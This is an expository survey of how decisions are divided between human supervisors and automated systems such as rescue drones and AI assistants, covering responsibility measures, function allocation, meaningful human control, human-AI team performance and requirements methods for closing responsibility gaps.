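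A supervisor on the loop usually sees only some of the machine's decisions, which lowers her share. Suppose the drone's model flags one picture in twenty, and the commander sees only those and rejects one in twenty of them. Her share is then about 0.05. She has no influence on the pictures the model doesn't flag, even if one of them shows the victim.

Douer and Meyer also predict the share from the abilities of the human and the machine. They describe each by its sensitivity (d′), which is how well it can tell a target from something that resembles one. Telling the two apart is hard at a d′ of 1 and much easier at 2.3. They assume that the human wants the same outcome as the machine's designers and makes the best possible use of all the information.

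Under these assumptions, the human's share falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, and is close to zero once it is more than three times the human's. If the human and machine are equally good, the human's share is between 40% and 60%, and if they are equally poor, it is between 60% and 80%. Douer and Meyer conclude that rules that only require a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person whom the machine clearly outperforms will contribute little in any position.

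### Does a random decision count?

The formula uses the machine's output and the final decision, but not the correct answer. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases, spread evenly over both answers, and two commanders each reverse 5% of its answers. Both have a responsibility share of 0.29, even if one reverses exactly the wrong answers, making every final decision correct, while the other reverses answers at random, lowering the proportion of correct decisions from 95% to about 90%.

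The results are even stranger in more extreme cases. A commander who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because an observer could predict all of her decisions. Douer and Meyer also assume that nothing inside the system distorts the signals, so any outcomes that a faulty radio link had changed would count toward the commander's share.

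One defense of the measure is that causal responsibility is not a merit, since someone who presses the wrong button has still contributed to the result. But Douer and Meyer also offer the number as a gauge of "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real influence over such systems. They claim only that such control requires some causal responsibility, so a share near zero usually means that the supervisor has control in name only, but a high share doesn't mean that she is doing any good. Finding that out requires checking whether the decisions are better with her than without her.

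### The experiment

The problem also appeared in the laboratory. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer than sound ones, but the lengths overlapped. A light showed an automatic classifier's verdict, red for defective and green for sound.

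Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (d′ = 1), and half saw easier ones (d′ = 2.3). Each student worked with two classifiers, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time, for 100 trials each. The first 50 trials were mainly for practice. A correct decision earned a point, rejecting a sound item cost one point, and accepting a defective item cost two. Douer and Meyer then calculated each student's share from the decisions and compared it with the prediction:

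| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% right | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% right | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% right | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% right | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right in three of the four cases. The exception was the students with the hard task and the good classifier, who should have almost always followed the light but relied on their own eyes far too often. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the classifier, while the classifier alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangle. Making good decisions worse therefore accounted for much of their 46% share.

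The students had a fairly accurate sense of their own influence. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the hard task rated their contribution at 2.5 with the good classifier and 4.3 with the poor one. The experiment was very different from a river search, though. The students judged one rectangle at a time, had 30 seconds to look at it, and had to click on every trial. They were in the loop, so the results provide little evidence about a supervisor who can let decisions pass without acting.

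Douer and Meyer also calculated what would happen if the good classifier's designers cared much more than the inspectors about missing defects. The classifier would catch nearly all defects but also flag 65% of the sound items. The predicted share of an inspector with the hard task would rise from 12% to 73%, because a red light would be much weaker evidence of a defect. Similarly, setting a vision model's threshold low enough that it misses nobody would give the drone commander more influence and many more logs to reject.

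### Equal shares in the loop and on the loop

According to Douer and Meyer, a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have equal causal responsibility if one ignores timing. Their example is a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. In one version, it attacks a target only if the human approves. In the other, it attacks unless the human vetoes. In both, the human can also order an attack on an object that the machine classified as a non-target. Since the human judges every object and makes the final decision, the versions differ only in whether the human agrees by pressing a button or by doing nothing. All the probabilities are therefore the same in both versions, and so is the human's share of causal responsibility.

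This holds only if the human decides every time, but Baum and Laux define the two positions by what happens when the human contributes nothing. Suppose a commander agrees with the model whenever she looks at an alert, but misses one alert in ten at random. The model again gives its two answers equally often. If she has a veto, the drone tracks after every alert, and her share is zero. If the drone needs her approval, every missed alert keeps it from tracking, and her share is about 0.24. That number correctly describes her causal effect, because the drone would have tracked if she had answered. But an engineer who read it as evidence of active supervision would be crediting her for alerts she never saw.

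## Which decisions can be given to a human and which to a machine

A drone commander who confirms nearly everything the model flags may be careless, or her task may be one that nobody could do well from her console. Training can help with carelessness, but the second problem is a design fault that engineers can look for before they build the system. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call deciding who does what "function allocation".

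### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and his co-authors listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the time and five in which machines surpassed people:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
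| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and leaves the rest to people, but parts of the left-hand column are out of date. In the river search, models already do the detecting and recognising, and in newer designs they also do some of the judging. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

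A critic named Jordan raised a more basic problem in 1963. To compare a person with a machine, engineers have to describe the person's task in terms that apply to machines. Once they can describe it exactly in those terms, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so applying the comparison consistently would leave people with nothing to do. Fitts had noticed this paradox himself and in 1962 described making the list as a trap he had fallen into.

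In practice, designers often give people the wrong tasks. Many automate whatever the technology allows and leave people the rest, a practice critics call leftover allocation. The rest typically consists of unusual situations and emergencies, plus watching the machine for failures. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do this watching badly. Fitts and his co-authors had also warned about this, suggesting that machines should monitor people and advising great caution in assuming that a person could take over when a complex machine broke down.

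Another objection is that automating a task changes the rest of the work. When drones search a river in place of a firefighter with binoculars, the firefighter must now decide when to believe a vision model's alerts.

Defenders of the list reply that it was never meant as a procedure for assigning tasks, and that for decades it described fairly well which tasks engineers automated. But it compares people and machines in general, and whether a decision suits the drone commander also depends on what her screen shows and what her controls let her do.

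### The observe-and-control rule

In goal-oriented requirements engineering, engineers start with a goal for the whole system and split it into smaller goals until a single agent (a program, a device or a person) can take responsibility for each. According to van Lamsweerde, in *Requirements Engineering* (2008), an agent can take sole responsibility for a goal only if it can observe what the goal depends on and control what the goal constrains. For a human supervisor, this test takes into account what the screen shows and what the controls allow.

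*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) illustrates the rule with a mine pump. The goal is for the pump's motor to run whenever the water is high. The control program cannot directly observe the water or start the motor. It receives a signal from a sensor and sets a switch, so it can be responsible only for turning the switch on when the signal is on. The sensor is responsible for matching the signal to the water level.

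Letier and van Lamsweerde define the rule formally. An agent can realise a goal if there is some set of instructions, using only what the agent observes and controls, for which

RUN(agent) = HIST(goal)

RUN(agent) is the set of courses of events that are possible when the agent follows its instructions, and HIST(goal) is the set of courses of events that the goal permits. The two sets have to be equal because an agent could otherwise meet many goals by ruling out behaviour that the goals allow. For example, a program that cannot observe the water could keep the switch on all the time. The switch would then be on whenever the water was high, but it could never be switched off at low water, which the goal allows.

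They prove that an agent cannot realise a goal if at least one of five conditions holds, and that it can if none of them does:

| What stands in the way | Example in the river search |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot observe something the goal depends on | The commander must find every victim but sees only alerts |
| The agent cannot control something the goal constrains | The commander must bring the victim ashore but does not steer the boat |
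| The goal depends on the future | A drone must turn back ten minutes before its camera fails |
| Circumstances can make the goal impossible | The drones must film a victim who is under water |
| The goal has no deadline | The commander must review every sighting "eventually" |

The missing deadline matters because an agent could put off the task forever without ever breaking the rule.

When an agent cannot realise a goal, engineers split the goal further. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of a hospital system that monitors patients' pulses. The goal is for a nurse to attend to any patient whose pulse becomes dangerous. The software cannot control the nurse, so they divide the goal in two: the software raises an alarm when the pulse is dangerous, and a nurse attends to the patient when the alarm sounds. The nurse's part is an expectation, because the software cannot enforce it.

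The division also changes the nurse's duty from responding to patients in danger to responding to alarms. If the software misses a dangerous pulse, she has met all her requirements in the document, but the patient still gets no help.

### "No victim is missed"

Suppose a fire department writes the following requirement:

> The drone commander shall ensure that no victim in the search area is missed.

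Whether this goal is met depends on where the victims are, but the commander sees only the pictures that the model scores at 0.8 or higher. If the model gives a real victim a score of 0.4, her screen looks the same as it would if nobody were there, so she cannot respond differently however attentive she is. She therefore fails the observe-and-control rule. She could order the boat to search the whole stretch whatever the drones report, but that would be like never switching off the pump, and the department would hardly need the drones.

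Splitting the goal in the way Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest gives four smaller ones:

1. The flight-planning software sends a camera over every part of the search area.
2. The vision model gives every visible person a score of at least 0.8.
3. The drone alerts the commander within two seconds of such a score.
4. The commander confirms every alert whose picture shows a person, within 20 seconds.

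The commander can be responsible for the fourth goal if the pictures are clear enough. The goal refers to the picture because she can observe the picture but not the river. It is still an expectation, so the department has to plan for the times when she doesn't meet it.

The second goal is the difficult one because no vision model recognises every visible person. Letier and van Lamsweerde allow goals to have a tolerance, so the department might accept a model that detects 95% of people visible for at least two seconds. The document would then state that the system may miss one in twenty of them. The people who chose the model and the threshold would be responsible for that figure, because they could test the model and change the threshold. The original requirement leaves these misses unstated and makes the commander responsible for them.

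The department could also let the commander observe more, though this would take up her time. With a lower threshold, she would see more of the victims, but also more logs. A random sample of the pictures the model rejected would help her estimate how often it misses people, but would probably not include the one picture that shows a missed victim.

The rule gives only a yes or no answer, so it can exclude impossible assignments but can't show which of two possible ones is better. A commander with a clear picture of the situation passes even if she misjudges half of what she sees.

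### Five requirements for an allocation

An assignment that works for each decision separately can still fail as a whole. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014), a review based on problems in aviation and similar fields, gives five requirements that every allocation should meet:

1. **Each agent can perform each of its functions.** The observe-and-control rule covers part of this, and skill covers the rest.
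2. **Each agent can perform all of its functions together.** In the use case, the commander checks alerts, confirms tracking, monitors a battery and recalls drones. Each is easy alone, but they may all come at once. Average workload is a poor guide here, just as a fire station cannot base its staffing on a quiet day.
3. **The allocation needs only a reasonable amount of teamwork.** Dividing work creates more work, such as asking, confirming and waiting. Machines often add to it by interrupting at bad moments, because they cannot sense that a person is busy.
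4. **The allocation fits the way the work unfolds.** If a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch while the automation controls its engines, a change of speed also changes the pitch, and the pilot has to compensate. Similarly, a drone that starts to track leaves a gap in the search pattern, so whoever permits the tracking also affects the search.
5. **The designers choose the allocation deliberately and early.** After they have built the software and the console, changes may cost so much that the organisation tries to repair a bad allocation with training and procedures.

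Many of these problems become visible only when people and machines work together in a simulation or in real operations. To find them, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) offers metrics for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the working environment. The requirements can also conflict. Asking the commander about fewer sightings lightens her workload but leaves her less familiar with what the drones are doing. Pritchett and Feigh (2013) concluded that no single design can maximise everything people want from automation.

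Engineers still face these choices in new and old industries. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues expect new nuclear power plants to be highly automated, so operators will need new kinds of information to track what the plant is doing.

### Meaningful human control

Feigh and Pritchett observe that when designers assign a function to a machine, they usually ask only whether it can do the job, without asking who will be responsible for the result, as they do when they assign a function to a person. Automated systems therefore often have the authority to act while a person remains responsible for what they do.

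The debate about autonomous weapons produced a name for what such a person lacks: meaningful human control. An influential account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sets two conditions for it. The system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person who designs or uses it has to understand both its technical behaviour and its moral significance. These conditions are hard to build from, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four more practical properties:

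- The system has explicit limits on where it may operate, which include moral limits as well as technical ones. A rescue drone might be able to film through bedroom windows along the river, but it should not.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.
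- People have the ability and authority to control the system, in proportion to their responsibility.
- Each action of the machine has an explicit link to people who know that they are responsible for it.

The third property, which is also Abbink's rule, matters most for the division of decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take its core from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, and one can write it as a chain:

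ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they are unable to control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver may have full authority to take over from an automated car, but has little ability to do so if the car warns them only a second before a crash. A manager who approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has authority but uses none of their ability.

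The drone commander has the authority to send the drones over the same stretch again, but when the model fails to flag a victim, she has no ability to know that she should. A job description that makes her "responsible for the outcome of the search" therefore includes responsibility for misses she can't detect. The department can fix this by giving her better information or by limiting her responsibility to the alerts she sees.

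Reducing responsibility is the easier fix, and the chain alone would let a department keep reducing it until nobody was responsible for anything. The fourth property prevents this. If the commander is not responsible for the victims the model misses, the document must name someone who is.

These properties form a well-argued but untested checklist. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed them by combining ideas from engineering, philosophy and design, and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but did not compare systems that have the properties with systems that lack them. There is also no common scale for ability, authority and responsibility, so the chain is useful for finding large mismatches but not small ones.

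### Do people and AI decide better together?

A designer who cannot choose between the commander and the model may want both to judge every picture. This helps only if together they outperform the better of the two alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

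The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
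| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference across the experiments, so a confidence score next to the picture may not improve the commander's judgement.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence again points to a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI and extract their results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever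 was better (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to *g* = −0.20.

The 2026 analysis did not clearly replicate the encouraging earlier result for people who outperform the AI. People working with the AI did much better than people working alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger.

Both analyses average results across very different tasks. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analyses are therefore better evidence about a commander who must judge every alert than about one who may let the drone's decision stand.

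### When a second judgement helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out mathematically when a combination can succeed. They sort cases by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. Suppose that the shared answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree. The final decision can then differ from the AI's only where the two disagree, so the combination beats the AI alone exactly when

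P(person right, AI wrong, final decision right) > P(person wrong, AI right, final decision wrong)

For the person and the AI together to outperform the AI alone, the person's helpful overrides have to outnumber the harmful ones. For them to outperform the person alone as well, the AI has to correct the person more often than it misleads them.

Suppose the model judges 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. The commander corrects six of its ten mistakes but also overrules it in eight cases where it was right. Together they get 88 right, two fewer than the model alone. With a more accurate model, the commander has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule.

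This condition treats all mistakes as equally serious, which a rescue service would not. If the commander's eight harmful overrides each sent a drone to a log, while her six helpful ones each stopped the system from ignoring a swimmer, her oversight would be well worth keeping.

Campagner and colleagues also examined seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people corrected the AI less when it was much better than they were, and the combination lost its advantage. But combinations could succeed even when people were biased towards the AI's answer, provided that the two tended to make different mistakes. A commander who looks at the same blurred picture as the model will often make the same mistakes, so she is more useful if she has information the model lacks.

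*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper on AI in research, recommends establishing who is more competent at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when both should judge independently before they communicate.

Designers can also give each party a different part of the decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this in advance, too few for a clear result. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the human and the AI. They call this exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

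In the river search, designers could split the alert into two decisions. The drone can decide whether the picture shows a person, since it has the picture and may well be better than the commander at interpreting it. The commander can decide whether that person is the victim, because she hears on the radio that two firefighters are wading near the bridge. She can observe what her decision depends on, and her mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the model's.

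## How analysts find and write down the division of decisions

Most of an analyst's work is finding the decisions and asking firefighters who should make them. Once someone has noticed that a sighting involves two decisions, "Is this a person?" and "Is this the victim?", separating them is easy. Researchers have proposed several aids for this work, including a vocabulary with a list of questions, an extended model of the drone's control loop, hazard analysis, and a table of mismatches between people's roles and a system's behaviour.

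### A vocabulary for missions

Agrawal and colleagues begin with a meta-model. This is a diagram that fixes what a description of a mission may contain and how the parts connect, much as a blank form fixes what an applicant can enter. They derived it from the river search and four other uses of drones: delivering defibrillators, watching traffic accidents, sampling water and finding people who have fallen overboard. Its main elements are:

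| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A complex task that a drone carries out by itself | Searching, tracking, delivering |
| Autonomous decision | A choice the software makes and records a reason for | Which drone takes over the tracking |
| Permission | Whether the software may make that choice at the moment | "May track without asking" |
| Knowledge base | What people and drones currently know about the mission | Positions, battery levels, wind |
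| Human interaction | A person's way of affecting the drones | Providing information, changing a permission, issuing a command |

The three kinds of human interaction leave different amounts of the decision to the machine. Suppose a firefighter knows that fallen trees at a river bend often trap people. She can add this to the knowledge base, and the drones then decide whether to search the bend sooner or fly lower over it. If she instead commands a drone to go there, she makes that decision herself. An analyst who writes only that "the firefighter can intervene" hasn't specified who decides where to search.

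Withdrawing a permission can switch off a safety feature. Drones normally fly home when their batteries run low, but in discussions with the US Navy, Agrawal and colleagues learned of a case where they should not. If a drone finds someone in the sea and no other drone or rescuer is near, it should stay, land on the water when its battery dies and serve as a beacon. The software would automatically withdraw the drone's permission to fly home, and a human could restore it.

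Changing permissions frequently can make supervision harder. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent changes of autonomy level left supervisors less aware of the situation, because they had to keep reassessing what the machines would do.

The meta-model has no element for individual people or drones. Agrawal and colleagues left them out because they wanted to describe interactions rather than record which drone has which role. As a result, an analyst can write that "a human" may override a choice without specifying whether that is the drone commander or the incident commander. The meta-model also has no place to record who is accountable for it.

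### Seventeen questions

To fill in the meta-model for a particular mission, Agrawal and colleagues wrote 17 "probing questions" for analysts to explore with the people who will use the system. The opening question of each group finds the points where people and drones interact, and the rest explore the details:

| Group | Number | Opening question | Further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | 2 | What do people and drones need to know? | When and how they get it |
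| Feedback and commands | 4 | When should a human step in? | What triggers this, what the human provides, how the drone should respond |
| Explanations | 4 | When must a drone explain itself? | Why, with what information, and when the human might then override it |
| Autonomy levels | 7 | When and where do drones decide for themselves? | What they need to know, what they may normally decide, what limits them, how and by whom the level changes, what extra support people then need |

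Each question has a label that shows which elements of the meta-model the answer belongs to. In the case of a tracking drone with a low battery, the main steps are:

1. **When and where do drones decide for themselves?** A drone with a low battery has to fly home, but if it is tracking a victim, it first asks the others for a replacement. They choose one among themselves. The analyst enters "find replacement" as a role.
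2. **What information do they need?** They need the positions of all the drones.
3. **What limits this freedom, and how can it change?** A drone may serve as a replacement only if it has permission.
4. **When should a human step in?** The firefighters want to be able to override the choice for any reason, so the analyst adds a command for replacing a drone.
5. **How should the drone respond?** The drone that receives the command must start tracking.

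The analyst then draws the order of events. The first drone starts looking for a replacement, the commander assigns the tracking to a second drone, and the first drone's search for a replacement stops. In the sentence pattern from Rolls-Royce, this might read:

> When the drone commander assigns the tracking to a drone, that drone shall start tracking, and the drone with the low battery shall stop looking for a replacement.

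Without the second half, the drones might choose another replacement, and two of them would leave the search to film the same person.

*Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (Cleland-Huang and Agrawal, 2020) describes a problem that the requirement still doesn't address. A person who picks a specific drone may pick an unsuitable one, such as one whose battery is also low. If the person gives the command to the whole group instead, the software can choose a suitable drone. An analyst therefore has to find out whether the commander's right to override includes the right to make a bad choice.

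None of the 17 questions covers what happens when the human doesn't answer. The analyst can record that the commander confirms a sighting, what prompts her to do so and what the drone does with her answer, without discussing how long the drone waits for it. The questions also don't cover who is accountable for the outcome.

To show that the questions work beyond the river search, Agrawal and colleagues applied them to a mission at a burning building, where several drones make a three-dimensional model and change their plan after firefighters report smoke on another side. The researchers answered the questions themselves, retrospectively, using what firefighters had told them in brainstorming sessions in 2019, rather than testing the questions in live interviews. The example shows that the vocabulary can describe a second kind of mission, but it provides no evidence that the questions help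 an analyst find decisions that an ordinary interview would miss.

### Adding people to the control loop

Later work by the same group includes a rule for unanswered requests. The work builds on MAPE-K, a standard design for software that adapts itself. In this design, the software monitors its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. For example, a drone might detect fog, plan to fly lower and slower, and then adjust its flight.

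The loop is meant to run without people. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, add a human part to each phase:

| Phase | What the drone does | What the extension adds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads its sensors | Data on people's instructions, workload and response times |
| Analyse | Works out whether a change is needed | Displays of its state and reasons; observations from people |
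| Plan | Chooses a change | Ways for people to alter the plan; fewer or different alerts if they respond slowly |
| Execute | Carries out the change | Requests for help when its confidence is low |

They base these additions on eight qualities of good teamwork between people and machines, such as a person's ability to predict the machine's next step and redirect it. The list comes from the *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The guide includes questions for analysts about each quality. To write requirements about predictability, for instance, analysts have to find out how reliable each automated task is in different conditions.

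In the fog, the extended loop would continue after the drone had slowed down. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes how the drone explains its change to a supervisor, who orders it to return to its original speed but stay low because she knows a storm is approaching. The drone has good information about visibility, but its sensors cannot detect the coming storm.

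Cleland-Huang and colleagues present teaming as a third arrangement, alongside having a human in the loop or on the loop. Their example is a drone that can drop a flotation device to a swimmer. With a human in the loop, the drone waits until someone sends it. With a human on the loop, it may set off by itself, and the human can cancel the delivery. In a team, the human and the drone weigh the options and decide together, because a float dropped just as the rescue boat arrives could get in the crew's way.

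However, "jointly" is a poor word for a requirement because it doesn't specify whether the drone drops the float if the commander's decision differs from the drone's, or if she is still deciding when it reaches the swimmer. An engineer can still apply Baum and Laux's test by switching off the console and seeing whether the float drops.

### A rule for silence

Cleland-Huang and colleagues specify what happens if nobody answers the drone's alert about a sighting it classifies as unreliable. The human is supposed to watch the video and select "confirm" or "reject". If no answer comes within a waiting period, the system logs a "human failure to respond", and "responsibility reverts" to the drone.

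This fills the gap that the probing questions left, but it leaves the drone to assess the sighting alone. The drone requested confirmation because it could not do that reliably. The rule also does not specify whether the drone then starts to track or flies on. If it starts to track, the request for confirmation only gave the supervisor time to veto the tracking.

Only role responsibility can revert to a drone, so the document still has to name an accountable person. The log entry already implicates the commander because it records a human failure, even if she was dealing with four other alerts. This is how a moral crumple zone starts. A fairer entry would include the time, the number of open alerts and whether this one was visible on her screen.

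To avoid overloading people, DroneResponse always displays essential alerts but shows others only while the total stays below a maximum. These other alerts have priorities from 1 to 5, which both the people and the software can change during a mission. If the designers don't classify a request for confirmation as essential, the system might hide it and then log the commander's failure to answer. Under the observe-and-control rule, she can't be responsible for answering a request she can't observe.

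In the 2024 version, Cleland-Huang and colleagues separate messages that need an answer from those that only inform. This helps an analyst because every message that needs an answer also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no answer comes. In the system they describe, each human command is guaranteed to reach a drone exactly once, but the drones' status reports are not guaranteed to arrive. "The commander's screen shows the current state of each drone" is therefore an environment assumption that will sometimes be false.

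The 2024 version also contains a model that estimates how busy the supervisor is, so that a drone can consider this when deciding whether to ask for help. The model counts the drones and alerts on the supervisor's screens and measures how quickly she has been responding, because questionnaires are impractical during a rescue and few people would want a heart-rate monitor. To protect privacy, it doesn't keep the data after the session. *HM-Req* (2026) proposes a framework for building human values such as privacy into requirements for monitoring people.

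If drones request fewer confirmations when the commander is busy, the division of decisions changes with her workload. She might have ten sightings to confirm in a quiet hour and two in a hectic one, and wrongly conclude that the drones had detected less. Analysts who specify this adaptation should therefore also require the system to show her which decisions the drones have started to make without her.

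### When the human and the machine undo each other's actions

A machine may reverse a person's override. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call it a "tug-of-war" when a person and a machine keep reversing each other's actions. Their main example is the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, automatic software wrongly calculated that the plane's nose was too high and pushed it down. The pilots pulled it up and the software pushed it down again, repeatedly, until the plane crashed.

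A drone could do something similar over a sunny river. Reflections from the water disturb its altitude readings, so a safety rule makes it land. The commander orders it to climb, but once her command is complete, the same rule makes it land again. Since machines react faster than people, the machine's decision will often override the person's.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest that the system should detect such a cycle and reduce the drone's autonomy until a human restores it. The example shows that an analyst who writes "the commander can override the landing" also has to specify how long the override lasts and which automatic rules it suspends.

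The evidence for the extended loop comes from the group's own drones. By 2024, the group had tried some of the additions in a simulator and others in real flights. It warns that human-machine partnerships may look very different in other fields, such as those where one person works with one machine.

### Starting from the accident

People who describe their work tend to describe it going well, but hazard analysis starts with a dangerous outcome and works back to what could cause it. Vierhauser, Al Islam and colleagues (2021) write in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* that traditional safety analysis concentrates on system faults and pays little attention to hazards involving users. Their "hazard trees" for small drones connect each hazard to the points where humans interact with the system, the factors that make the interaction dangerous, and possible mitigations.

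A real crash shows what such an analysis can contribute. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal report that one drone crashed when a person took over from the software with a handheld controller, because the throttle was in the wrong position. In the terms of a hazard tree, the analysis might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The drone crashes during a handover |
| Human interaction point | Control passes from the software to the handheld controller |
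| Hazard factor | The throttle is not in a position for stable flight |
| Mitigation | The software keeps control until the throttle is in the right position |

The mitigation changes who is in control, so it belongs in the division of decisions. It also introduces a hazard, because people sometimes take manual control when a drone is malfunctioning, and leaving the software in control may then be a mistake. The analyst therefore has to go through the tree again with the mitigation in place.

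Vierhauser and colleagues checked how well their trees covered recent drone incidents and asked six experts to use them on several scenarios. They report that the trees covered a wide variety of uses well and helped the experts think about safety. Six experts are too few to show how many hazards remain undiscovered. The trees are specific to small drones, so a hospital would have to build its own. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a follow-up in which engineers test a drone system with unexpected human inputs.

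### Commands that a drone may refuse

Another hazard arises when a person steering a distant drone cannot see which way it is facing, because "forward" could mean any direction. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) have the drone turn to face the person and interpret every direction from the person's point of view, so when the person says "right", the drone moves to its own left.

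They also treat each command as a request. The drone interprets it, works out a path and carries it out only if four conditions hold:

Safe = terrain safe ∧ separation safe ∧ flight limits respected ∧ confidence adequate

The symbol ∧ means "and". The path must stay clear of the ground and obstacles and keep enough distance from other drones. The flight limits allow, for example, a sideways step of at most one metre. The confidence condition covers the drone's confidence in its interpretation of the request, its own position and its neighbours' positions. If the terrain or another obstacle is in the way, the drone shortens the movement until it is safe, or rejects it if no safe version exists.

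This reverses the usual roles, because the drone's checks can block a human command. The commander can say "go left", but the drone moves only if its own checks succeed. Agrawal and colleagues list obeying "regardless of its current environmental knowledge" as one possible way for a drone to respond to a command. Nelson and colleagues rule that out for these small movements, and have so far tried their approach only in a laboratory, with spoken commands and buttons on a screen.

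A document that gives a human the right to override should list the commands the machine may refuse. If the drone refuses a command, the commander should also learn of it immediately, since she might otherwise believe the drone is on its way.

### From roles to responsibility gaps

The methods from drone research describe what people and machines do to each other, but say little about whether a person is able to bear the responsibility that comes with a role. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, make this their starting point. Their method is for software that contains generative AI, such as language models, and it looks for responsibility gaps before anyone builds the system. It has four steps:

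1. **System pattern.** The analyst rates how often humans can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see, and adds anything else that matters, such as how sensitive the data is.
2. **Human role.** For each person, the analyst records the level of authority (operational, supervisory or audit) and the kind of involvement, such as approving or monitoring.
3. **Responsibility gap.** The analyst pairs the system pattern with each role and looks for a mismatch.
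4. **Requirements.** The analyst derives requirements that close each gap, using an existing method such as goal-oriented requirements engineering.

The two ratings in the first step give four patterns:

| | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can intervene often** | Co-generation, as with a writing assistant | Blind steering, as with opaque live recommendations |
| **Humans can rarely intervene** | Review and approve, as with a generated report | Autonomous generation, as with automatic summaries |

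Mao and colleagues combine these with five common human roles into a table of 20 possible gaps, so that an analyst can look up a combination instead of starting from nothing. The entries for autonomous generation are:

| Role | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| Operator, who controls the system directly | Is accountable for results of a process they can't see |
| Reviewer, who approves results | Approves results without the authority to change them |
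| Coordinator, who oversees the process | Shares responsibility with others, and nobody is clearly accountable |
| Maintainer, who corrects faults | Acts only after harm has occurred, so nobody is responsible for preventing it |
| Auditor, who checks afterwards | Can only judge justifications given after the event |

### The contract-review case

Mao and colleagues demonstrate the method on an AI assistant in a law firm. The assistant reads a draft contract, marks risky clauses and suggests changes. A paralegal approves or edits the suggestions, and a senior lawyer oversees the process but rarely intervenes.

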